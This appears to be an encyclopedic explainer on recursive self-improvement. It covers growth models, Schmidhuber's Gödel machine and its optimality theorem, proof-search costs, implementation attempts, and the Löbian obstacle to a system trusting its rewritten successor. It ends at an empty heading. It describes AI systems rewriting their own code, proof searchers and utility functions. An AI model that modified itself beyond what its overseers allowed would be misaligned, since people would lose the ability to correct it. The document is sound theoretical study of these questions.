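# Formal models and theoretical limits of recursive self-improvement: Gödel machines and beyond

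## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system's changes to itself also make it better at finding further changes. The usual example is an AI system that designs AI systems. A more capable version is better at designing, so its successor is more capable again. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo humans at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later researchers built formal models of this process. The best known is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. Other researchers looked for reasons why any such process must stall.

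Parts of the process are now ordinary engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that revise their own answers, train on data they generated themselves, or rewrite the software around a language model. It also cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Researchers use "recursive self-improvement" both for all of this and for a hypothetical machine that improves without end, so it matters which definition an argument relies on.

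### Changing, improving, and improving at improving

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts self-changing software into three levels. The lowest is self-modification, where a program alters its own code without getting better. Some computer viruses do this to escape detection, changing how their code looks with each copy but not what it does.

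Self-improvement is the next level, and Yampolskiy's example is the genetic algorithm. Such a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random, scores each one by a fixed formula and breeds from the best. The solutions get better, but the procedure that varies and scores them stays the same, so gains shrink once the search has found the easy improvements.

A system at the level of recursive self-improvement can repeatedly replace its own algorithm with a different one, and each version is better than the last at producing the next. A program-writing program that kept inventing and adopting better methods of writing programs would qualify. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015 and called the concept purely theoretical. In his view, engineering a faster type of memory would count, but buying more memory of the same type would not, because it doesn't make the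 system better at improving itself.

Yampolskiy illustrates the gap between self-application and recursion with an optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into a faster program that does the same job. A compiler is itself a program, so it can process its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The example comes from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, and the figures are only illustrative, since Yampolskiy names no particular compiler and reports no measurements. The gains stop because an optimising compiler has to preserve what a program computes, so the new copy applies the same optimisations as the old one, only faster.

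Yampolskiy also separates direct RSI, in which the system itself makes all the modifications, from indirect RSI, in which humans or other AI systems take part. Using AI tools to build better AI tools is a limited form of indirect RSI, because the human programmers themselves stay the same. Chen and colleagues make a finer distinction based on who checks each improvement. A person may review every change, an automatic signal such as a test suite may check the changes while people audit the results, or the system may approve its own changes with no human review. In nearly all the work they surveyed, a human still audits the process.

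Definitions of RSI vary in strictness. For Yampolskiy, a true RSI system "gets better at getting better", escapes diminishing returns, and makes improvements that grow more substantial with time. He is not entirely consistent about this, since he later allows in the same paper that RSI software might manage only a finite number of significant rewrites. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term much more broadly, including for loops in which humans do most of the work and loops whose gains quickly fade. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the criteria by which they judge improvement. A loop that stalls after three rounds therefore counts as RSI for Ord but not for Yampolskiy, even though they don't disagree about what the loop does.

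### Recursion, acceleration and ceilings

Discussions of RSI tend to merge three claims: that the system gets better at improving itself, that its growth accelerates, and that its ability has no ceiling. *Against the singularity hypothesis* similarly separates the quantity that grows, the acceleration of its growth, and the break in human history that the acceleration would bring about. None of Yampolskiy's or Ord's definitions can settle the three claims, and each claim can hold without the others. For example, a system accelerates without improving itself if its owners add computers at an increasing rate, and one that gains a unit of ability every year forever has no ceiling but does not accelerate.

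A simple equation makes the differences visible:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is ability and dI/dt is the speed at which ability rises. The constant c sets the time scale, and the exponent p sets how strongly the speed depends on current ability. Ord says recent models of RSI commonly use this form, which comes from economics. With I = 1 at the start and c = 1, three values of p give very different growth paths.

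| p | Ability at time t | At t = 0.9 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | about 2.1 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | about 2.5 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | none: infinite at t = 1 |

At p = 0.5 returns diminish, so a system four times as able improves only twice as fast. Its ability still passes 100 at t = 18 and 10,000 at t = 198, and eventually passes every level. In general, an exponent below 1 gives diminishing returns but no ceiling. Yampolskiy's definition of RSI is stricter than "unbounded" because it excludes diminishing returns. An argument that returns must diminish can therefore rule out RSI in his sense without ruling out unlimited growth.

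The case p = 0.5 also shows that "accelerate" is ambiguous. Ability rises faster and faster in absolute units, but its percentage growth rate falls from 100% per unit of time at the start to about 17% when ability reaches 36. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The absence of a ceiling depends less on the scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. The only exceptions are measures with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers.

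Getting better at research need not make it go faster, either. Ord shows that in models that borrow from the growth economist Charles Jones, the exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how well extra research effort turns into progress and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is 2, then p is −0.5 and progress keeps slowing, even though each advance makes the system a better researcher by supplying more research labour for the next one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the same equation to AI software running on a fixed stock of computers, where growth heads for infinity if λ exceeds β, but warns that the model is highly simplistic.

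Two features of the table come more from the choice of equation than from anything in the world. One is the lack of a ceiling at p = 0.5. Ord points out that growth never stops if its rate is a pure power of I, but it can stop under a slightly different equation. One example is dI/dt = I − I²/1000. Starting from I = 1, growth speeds up until ability reaches 500, then slows, and ability never passes 1,000. The early part of this curve is hard to tell from the exponential one, so someone who measured only that part could not know there was a ceiling.

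The infinity at p = 2, where ability grows at a rate equal to its own square, requires the system to feed its gains back into itself continuously. If ability instead rises by its own square once per step, and every step takes the same time, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. This grows faster than any exponential, but ability stays finite at every step. Ord proves that a process made of separate steps can reach infinity in finite time only if the steps shorten quickly enough for their total duration to be finite. They do in Ray Solomonoff's 1985 scenario, where AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, first in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, for a total of four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real development cycles can shrink like that, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

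### The premise behind the induction

The best-known argument from RSI to superintelligence is a mathematical induction. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recast Good's reasoning in this form. Call the human designers AI0 and the first system more intelligent than they are AI1. Suppose AI1 exceeds its designers by some factor, say 10%. If every system that exceeds its maker by that factor can build a successor that exceeds it by the same factor, then AI1 builds AI2, AI2 builds AI3, and the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. Chalmers adds the condition that nothing, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of motivation, prevents the systems from using their abilities.

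The step from each system to the next rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. If every generation takes the same amount of time, the thesis implies growth at least as fast as the exponential curve of p = 1.

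He sees three ways in which it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. More intelligent systems might not be better designers. Or returns might diminish, with a 10% gain leading to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, ability levels off about 21% above its starting point. But the result depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is instead 10% divided by the number of the generation, the series starts with the same two gains but continues with 3.3% and 2.5%. Ability then has no ceiling, though it takes about 620 generations to double.

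Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold only until machines reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human ability, 49 successive gains of 10% are enough, so the argument is compatible with a ceiling on intelligence above that level. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible for an intuitive measure of intelligence. He remarks that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was modest, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. That is some reason to think small differences in ability can have large effects, but it is much weaker evidence that the effect repeats at each of 49 generations.

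### Notions from logic and computation

The Gödel machine and several of the supposed limits on RSI depend on a few ideas from mathematical logic. An axiom system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. For example, a very small system has the axiom "0 is even" and the rule "if n is even, then n + 2 is even". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. In this system, "0 is even; 2 is even; 4 is even" is a proof of its last statement, and a computer can check it.

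An axiom system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property. If we add the axiom "7 is even" to the tiny system, it proves falsehoods about 7, 9, 11 and every later odd number. But it remains consistent, because it cannot prove that any number is *not* even and so cannot contradict itself.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, states that any consistent axiom system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel constructed such a statement, G, which the system can prove equivalent to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, and hence that G is false,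 which would make it inconsistent. So a consistent system has no proof of G, which means G is true.

The theorem is about one axiom system at a time, and does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, as people often think. Adding G as a new axiom gives a system that proves G, though the enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own. Some systems are complete, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Since a consistent system cannot prove G, adding the *negation* of G produces no contradiction, and the result is a theory of arithmetic that is consistent but unsound, because one of its axioms is false.

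A function is computable if some program, given any input, produces the right output after finitely many steps. The standard definition uses Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. A program can check whether a given list of lines is a valid proof, but for consistent systems of the kind Gödel studied, no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. A program can generate every possible proof in turn and will find a proof of the statement if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

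O() notation describes how the resources a computation needs grow with the size n of its input. A method takes O(n²) steps if, for large n, the number of steps is at most some constant times n². The notation omits this constant, which can determine which method is faster in practice. For example, a method that takes 1,000,000·n steps is O(n), but for an input of size 1,000 it needs a billion steps, while a method that takes n² steps needs only a million. The O(n) method is faster only when n exceeds a million. Computer scientists call a method a "galactic algorithm" if its theoretical advantage begins only at input sizes too large to occur in practice. A method can therefore be proven optimal up to a constant factor and still be useless for every practical problem.

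## How the Gödel machine works and what it proves

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side on one computer. The problem solver does the machine's ordinary work and can be any existing program, however poor. The proof searcher looks for worthwhile changes to the machine's software, including changes to the searcher itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, assumes a computer with a single life of T steps and a utility function to maximise. In the standard version, utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

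u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the entire content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its surroundings, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value. Computing time affects the expected reward because the machine receives no reward while it searches for proofs.

### From axioms to a rewrite

To prove anything about future reward, the searcher needs axioms about everything the reward depends on. Schmidhuber lists six kinds.

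| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the memory | Unless a jump is due, the instruction pointer goes up by 1 |
| Reward | What earns reward and what computation costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | How the surroundings may react to outputs | Reactions follow some probability distribution from a given set |
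| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of bit strings | The standard axioms of probability theory |
| Initial state | The memory at step 1, software included | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for u above |

The searcher builds proofs with a small set of instructions that let it append an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, but not insert an invalid line. It can also copy part of the machine's current memory into a proof as a time-stamped fact, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". This lets a proof use the results of running a program, which is sometimes the quickest way to find out what the program does.

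A rewrite takes four steps:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, into a reserved part of memory. Running this program would overwrite some or all of the machine's software.
2. The searcher tries to prove that running the candidate at a specific future step, t₁, would be worthwhile.
3. A checking routine tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem and whether there is still time to act before t₁.
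4. If so, the routine changes a bit called *switchbit* from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts the candidate.

The target theorem has this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set to the value shown". The inequality holds if the machine's expected reward from running the candidate at t₁ (left side) is greater than its expected reward from keeping its present software and continuing to search (right side). A relaxed version replaces > with ≥, so that the machine also accepts changes that provably do not lower expected reward.

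A candidate rewrite can replace the solver, the searcher, the checking routine and the axioms, but not the clock or the inputs, which the hardware controls. It can replace the utility function only if the change scores better under the old one. A rewrite that simply gave the machine huge fictitious rewards would fail that test.

### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms describe the machine's starting software, and they are themselves part of that software. This looks circular: a program containing a full copy of itself would seem to need a copy inside the copy, and so on forever. But one stored text is enough if the program uses it twice, as in this instruction:

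> Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A quine is a program that prints its own code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains the general principle behind quines, Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. For every computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f(e) is a program that prints e, then e is a quine. If f(e) is a program that looks for proofs about e, then e looks for proofs about itself.

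A program is harder to read while it is running, because parts of its state, such as the instruction pointer, change many times during the reading. Schmidhuber's reading instruction therefore first checks whether reading could change the memory being read, and if so adds nothing to the proof. Even with a complete copy of its code, the machine still has to determine what the code will do, either by proof or by running it.

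### What the optimality theorem proves

Schmidhuber's main result, the Global Optimality Theorem, assumes that the utility function can be written formally and that the axiom system is consistent. Under these assumptions, any switch the machine makes because it has proved a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

The proof is short. If switchbit stays at 0, the machine keeps searching, so the right side of the target theorem already includes the benefit of every rewrite the search would later find. If waiting for one of those rewrites were at least as good as switching now, the theorem's inequality would be false, and the searcher could not have proved it.

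Suppose a machine has a million steps left, splits them equally between the solver and the proof searcher, and earns one point for each task, which takes the solver 100 steps. With no further rewrites, it will earn 5,000 points. A candidate that deletes the proof searcher and gives the solver all the time would earn 10,000, ignoring the cost of the rewrite. If the search would soon have found a way to do each task in 10 steps, waiting would earn nearly 50,000 points or more, and the target theorem for the deletion would be false. But if a one-step method exists and this searcher would never prove its value in the time left, the method doesn't affect the comparison. Deleting the searcher can then still count as "globally optimal", because the theorem compares the candidate with what this particular searcher would achieve, not with the best possible program.

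A switch can also count as optimal by a tiny margin. If the searcher would otherwise make the same deletion 1,000 steps later, waiting would earn 9,995 points, only five fewer than switching at once.

The theorem also covers later rewrites, because the left side of the inequality accounts for everything the new software will do, including its own rewrites. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" of self-improvement into one. But the machine must then prove in advance that its successor's rewrites will be good, and the Löbian obstacle hinders this proof when the successor relies on the same axioms.

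#### Is consistency enough?

The last step of the proof infers that the searcher cannot prove the inequality because the inequality is false. Schmidhuber justifies this step by consistency, but in general it needs soundness, at least for target theorems. A consistent system can prove a false inequality as long as it does not also prove its negation.

Consistency is enough when a finite calculation from the axioms can settle the comparison. If the lifetime is finite and known, and the axioms fully specify a deterministic environment, the system can prove the correct totals by calculating both futures step by step. If it is consistent, it cannot also prove incorrect ones. Consistency is also enough for claims that something never happens, provided that a finite calculation could confirm any counterexample. In both cases, the results are correct for the world the axioms describe, which may differ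 from the real one. If an environment axiom assigns 3 points to pressing a lever that actually gives none, the machine can make a bad switch even though the system is consistent.

If the machine's lifetime is unlimited, the conclusion of the Global Optimality Theorem can be false even when all the theorem's assumptions hold, including consistency, and every axiom about the hardware and the environment is true. Adding the negation of their Gödel sentence G to a set of true axioms produces a system that is consistent but unsound. It proves the false statement that G can be proved from the original axioms. Suppose the environment offers 1,000 points for finding such a proof, but only if the machine drops everything else and starts searching at once. Carrying on as before earns 10 points. The machine can prove that the search will succeed and that switching is therefore worth 1,000 points. It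 switches, but because no such proof exists, it searches forever and earns nothing.

Inconsistency would be worse, because in standard logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, including a target theorem for any candidate. A machine could become inconsistent while running if it copied an observation into a proof and the observation contradicted one of its axioms. Schmidhuber points out that axioms about probabilities avoid some of these contradictions, because an unlikely observation does not contradict an uncertain prediction.

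The assumption has stayed in the literature. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, repeats the theorem with consistency as its only logical condition, and Zhang and colleagues write that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison". Schmidhuber's heading for the theorem includes the words "given u and A", where A is the axiom system, so "optimal" could mean only "optimal according to the axioms". The theorem would then no longer guarantee that the machine gains anything by switching.

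### The cost of finding a proof

Going through all possible proofs in order of length takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher instead searches through programs that generate proofs, since a short program can generate a long proof if the proof has low algorithmic complexity. Each program w has a probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions, P(w) can be K^(−l), where l is the number of instructions in w.

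The search runs in phases. In phase i, every program w with a probability P(w) of at least 2^(−i) gets 2^i·P(w) steps, after which the searcher erases its temporary results. In phase 10, for example, a program with probability 1/4 gets 256 steps and one with probability 1/1,000 gets a single step. The time budget doubles with each phase, so every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs.

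Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal up to a constant factor. If some program w can write proofs for problems of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search needs O(f(k)/P(w)) steps. P(w) does not depend on k, so this bound is O(f(k)).

The constant can be enormous. With 10 instructions to choose from, a program 20 instructions long has a probability of 10^(−20), so the search takes around 10^20 times as long as the program itself. The program runs its first step in phase 67. If it needs 1,000 steps, it finishes in phase 77, after the search has taken about 10^23 steps in total. That is 3 million years at a billion steps per second, or a little over a day at a billion billion steps per second. A program 10 instructions longer would take the faster computer 30 million years.

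The method comes from Leonid Levin's universal search, which divides time among candidate programs in the same way but tests their answers directly. Levin's search works when answers are quick to check, but it cannot handle lifetime reward, because measuring the reward a behavior yields over a lifetime requires running it for that long. Proofs avoid this problem because a machine can check a proof about its future without waiting for that future to happen.

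Marcus Hutter's HSEARCH also uses proofs. Given a formal description of a problem, it looks for programs that provably solve it within a provable time limit, and spends most of its time running the one with the best limit found so far. It is as fast as the fastest provably correct program, apart from a factor just above 1 and an added constant that does not depend on the input. The constant covers the time spent searching for proofs and may be huge. Hutter's AIXI(t,l), a related design for maximising reward, goes through all proofs up to a length L before it acts, which takes on the order of L·2^L steps. For proofs of up to 1,000 bits, that is about 10^304 steps.

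The search procedure is fixed in all of Levin's and Hutter's designs, so the constants, which Schmidhuber says are typically far above 10^1000, are permanent. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher, and Schmidhuber claims it can therefore remove such constants wherever the gain is provable. His example is a machine that starts with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver, in a world where pressing a lever always brings reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that abandoning AIXI(t,l)'s long preparation and pressing the lever would bring more reward.

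The claim is correct, but the machine has to find that short proof with its initial searcher. If the shortest program that writes the proof has 20 instructions, the machine cannot remove anything until it has completed a search slowed by the factor of 10^20. Later proofs may take less time to find with an extension Schmidhuber describes, which spends half the search time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one. For the first proof, he suggests adding useful theorems as axioms but does not specify which ones.

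### Improvements the machine ignores

Schmidhuber concedes that a Gödel machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove worthwhile, however useful. Some improvements cannot be proved worthwhile from the machine's axioms, and environments and utility functions can be constructed for which no target theorem is ever provable. Others have proofs that would take more time or memory than the machine has. He replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

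That reply is too hasty, because people can adopt a stronger axiom system for reasons other than having derived its new axioms from the old ones. More importantly, people rarely ask for proof before they change something. A programmer who finds that a new version of a program is faster on a thousand typical inputs will usually keep it, and will usually be right. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" similarly let a learning program change itself, measured the reward that followed, and undid changes that were not followed by faster gains. It offered no guarantee of optimality, but it solved a task with a very large number of possible states.

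His best defence is that a Gödel machine could learn from experiments too. With suitable axioms about probability, it might prove that testing a new version for an hour and keeping the better one has a higher expected reward than not testing. It can prove this only if the axioms imply that performance in the test is a good enough guide to performance afterwards, which the programmer assumes.

### Attempts to build one

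The most sustained effort to build a Gödel machine was at IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Schmidhuber worked. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) reported in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* that they knew of no earlier full implementation and that their own was still under way. The paper appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a conference volume edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011).

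They found the original design awkward to program because it defined utility by summing over future time steps, and its target theorem mentioned switchbit but not the candidate program that switchbit would start. Their version uses continuations, data structures that represent what a program will do next. The target theorem directly compares "wait until t, then run the candidate" with "carry on as usual". The machine evaluates both with its present utility function, because otherwise a candidate could supply its own utility function that rated it highly.

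Steunebrink and Schmidhuber argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Until the first rewrite, the searcher only takes up a fixed share of computing time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. After the first rewrite, the argument depends on the axioms being true and on the utility function being well chosen. They do mention the second condition.

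By 2013 part of the engineering was in place. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink described Sleight, a system in which running programs can inspect and change their own code and internal state. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. He considered that problem solved, but was still working on describing the system's behaviour in a form it could reason about. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. He was also "not too optimistic" that anyone could simply start a Gödel machine and wait for it to become intelligent, and expected AI systems to need testing and correction as they grew.

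As of 2026, no full Gödel machine is known to exist. Zhang and colleagues find that practical self-improving systems, including several with "Gödel" in their names, use statistical estimates and benchmark tests instead of proof.

### What AI theorem provers change

Critics' earlier objection that automated theorem proving was too hard for the design to work is now much weaker. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*; Yam News, 2026). The proof settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. That month, a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. Writing for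 the committee in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) added that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit.

A prover of this kind would fit into the Gödel machine without any change to the theory. Schmidhuber's search works with any initial probabilities, and K^(−l) is just the choice to make when nothing is known about which proofs are likely to work. If a trained prover gave the 20-instruction program a probability of one in a thousand, the constant would fall from 10^20 to 1,000. The prover would not have to be reliable, since the machine checks every proof and a bad suggestion only wastes time.

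But proving a target theorem requires axioms about the world as well as the agreed definitions and axioms that a mathematical proof starts from. Suppose an AI assistant's reward is the approval of its users, and the candidate rewrite is a small change to its neural network's weights. The weights are numbers in memory, so the hardware and initial-state axioms can describe them exactly. To prove that the change will increase approval, the machine would also need axioms from which it could derive, at least as probabilities, what people will ask and how they will react to the answers, and nobody knows how to write such axioms.

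Schmidhuber responds to such worries by pointing out that any assumption researchers can state in a scientific paper can also become an axiom, but this doesn't make the assumption correct. Strong axioms about users would allow many proofs but would probably be false in some cases. Very weak ones, such as that users' behaviour follows some computable probability distribution, are more likely to be true but give the machine little basis for choosing one set of weights over another.

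Better provers help most with rewrites whose value hardly depends on the environment. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's own subroutines. The machine has to prove that the new code gives the same results in fewer steps, and that the time saved is worth more than the resources used to make the change. It could go further than an ordinary optimising compiler by adopting any algorithm that provably gives the same results with fewer resources. It still could not prove that retraining the assistant's network would lead to better answers.

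## How a system can justify trusting its rewritten self

A rewrite is worth making only if the new version behaves well, including when it rewrites itself again. The old version cannot work out everything the new one will do, because a successor that predictable would hardly be an improvement. The old version therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor's decisions, which could come from a proof about how the successor decides or from tests of how well it performs.

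### The Löbian obstacle

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent axiom system of the kind his first theorem covers cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which M. H. Löb published in 1955, extends this to individual statements. Any such system that proves "if A has a proof in this system, then A is true" also proves A. So the system can prove that its proofs of A are reliable only when it can prove A.

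Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system S proves "if S proves A, then A" but does not prove A. Then adding "not A" to S as an axiom produces no contradiction. The enlarged system proves that S does not prove A, since otherwise A would be true. But "S does not prove A" is equivalent to "S remains consistent when 'not A' is added", so the enlarged system proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

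*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act only once it has proved some statement A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same axioms, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine can now conclude that A has a proof, but it cannot conclude that A is true without checking the proof line by line. Its programmer could let it act whenever it establishes that a proof of A exists. That doesn't help if the machine needs to prove that A(n) holds for every n and can show only that, for each n, A(n) has a proof.

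Fallenstein and Soares show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that self-modification runs into the same difficulty. Their agent has a default action and takes a different one only if it has proved that the alternative's expected utility is at least as high. Suppose one available action installs a successor of the same design. The natural argument for approving that action is that the successor will do at least as well as its default, because it will take either the default or an action it has proved to be at least as good.

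This argument assumes that what the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the agent's own axioms, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove this only if it can also prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible choice. The agent therefore cannot approve the successor by this argument, even though an outsider who believes the axioms are sound can see that the change is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

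### Why trust cannot simply be an axiom

Adding the axiom "whatever this system proves is true" does not solve the problem, because it makes the system inconsistent. Applied to the statement 0 = 1, the axiom lets the system prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows is impossible for a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the error with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed eventually and does not care when or by whom. By default, it presses the button now. If it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step, with the same code. It reasons that it will then either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

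The mistake does not depend on the details of formal logic. Researchers have found versions of it in two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one of which used probabilities instead of proofs. An agent that relies on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, presses the button because it cannot justify waiting. The obstacle thus blocks some bad decisions as well as good ones, and a remedy has to permit the good ones without allowing endless delay.

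### Successors with different axioms

One partial solution gives each successor a weaker axiom system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each system Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can approve no more in this way. Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number, and each successor can prove less than the system that approved it.

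Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems that runs the other way. Each system can prove that the next one is right, but only about statements of the form "for every number l, a certain property holds", where a program can check the property for any given l. "Up to time l, the AI has not destroyed the world" is such a property if a computer can simulate the environment. An agent using these systems can justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total reward also fit this form if later rewards count for less and all the quantities are computable.

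The restriction excludes "Someone will eventually press the button", the kind of promise on which the procrastination paradox depends, because no finite amount of waiting can refute it. It also excludes legitimate goals of the same form, such as eventually finding a proof.

Weaver instead adds a new notion, "assertible", to the axiom system. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, though it cannot in general infer that an assertible statement is true. The programmer therefore has to authorise the machine to act on assertible statements. This is safe for statements of ordinary arithmetic if the original axioms are sound, because the enlarged system then never proves that a false one is assertible. But the machine must use a weaker logic, in which it cannot assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

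### Does the obstacle stop a Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines meet the same obstacle. If a rewritten machine would keep the same axioms, the present machine cannot prove those axioms consistent, let alone sound. Fallenstein and Soares also see a problem with the target theorem, which requires switching to be strictly better than carrying on. The machine cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they are, carrying on might lead it to "prove" the value of any policy. That policy could happen to be the best one, in which case switching would not be strictly better.

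That further argument is too broad. In Schmidhuber's lever example, a candidate that starts pressing at once earns the maximum reward at every remaining step. A machine that carries on and switches later has already lost some reward, however good its later choice turns out to be, so comparing the two requires no trust in later proofs. The obstacle blocks only rewrites whose value depends on the successor's proofs being right, but these include most of what recursive self-improvement is supposed to involve.

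Schmidhuber responds to worries about later rewrites by arguing that any proof of the target theorem already covers them. The machine may still be unable to find such a proof, because its successor will choose rewrites using proofs from the same axioms.

The obstacle affects even his easy case, doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, because a faster searcher makes its later rewrites sooner. If unsound axioms would lead it to a harmful rewrite, the speed-up makes the harm happen sooner, and the machine cannot rule this out without trusting its axioms, which it lacks the grounds to do. It can avoid the problem by giving the saved time to the problem solver, so that the searcher still finds the same proofs at the same moments. The later rewrites are then the same with or without the speed-up, but the faster version gets more work done in the meantime.

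A limited lifetime offers another solution in principle. If the successor can write proofs only up to a certain length, the present machine can go through all of them in advance. It will then have proved for itself any target theorem that the successor could prove. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns proofs of any length. But the machine would have to do all of its successor's work beforehand, through an exhaustive search like the one AIXI(t,l) makes before it acts.

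### Trust based on probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to look for agents that have no incentive to change their later selves. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which chooses, for each observation, the response that looks best according to the agent's original beliefs.

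In the simplest case, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If its environment reacts only to its behaviour, not to how it makes decisions, every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. This is easy to prove, but the agent has to work out all its future decisions in advance.

Their main theorem covers an agent that makes each decision separately, without knowing what it will decide later. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, under five assumptions:

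- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as the same outward behaviour by an agent that already had the new response.
- Each modification changes the response to one observation and cannot force another modification.
- The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule.
- It expects its separate decisions to fit together.
- It values its best future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice was.

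The fourth assumption can fail in simple cases. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red button and a green one, with no memory of the first choice. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. Demski and colleagues consider the fifth assumption rather strong and compare it to knowing how good a chess move will be before finding the move.

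The second assumption is the most restrictive for recursive self-improvement, because it excludes any change that leads to further changes. The theorem also gives the agent a reason to stay as it is, because an agent that already chooses the best action by its own standards has nothing to gain from a rewrite. Real systems have room to improve because their computing power is limited, but Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures about extending their results to such systems.

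### Testing instead of proving

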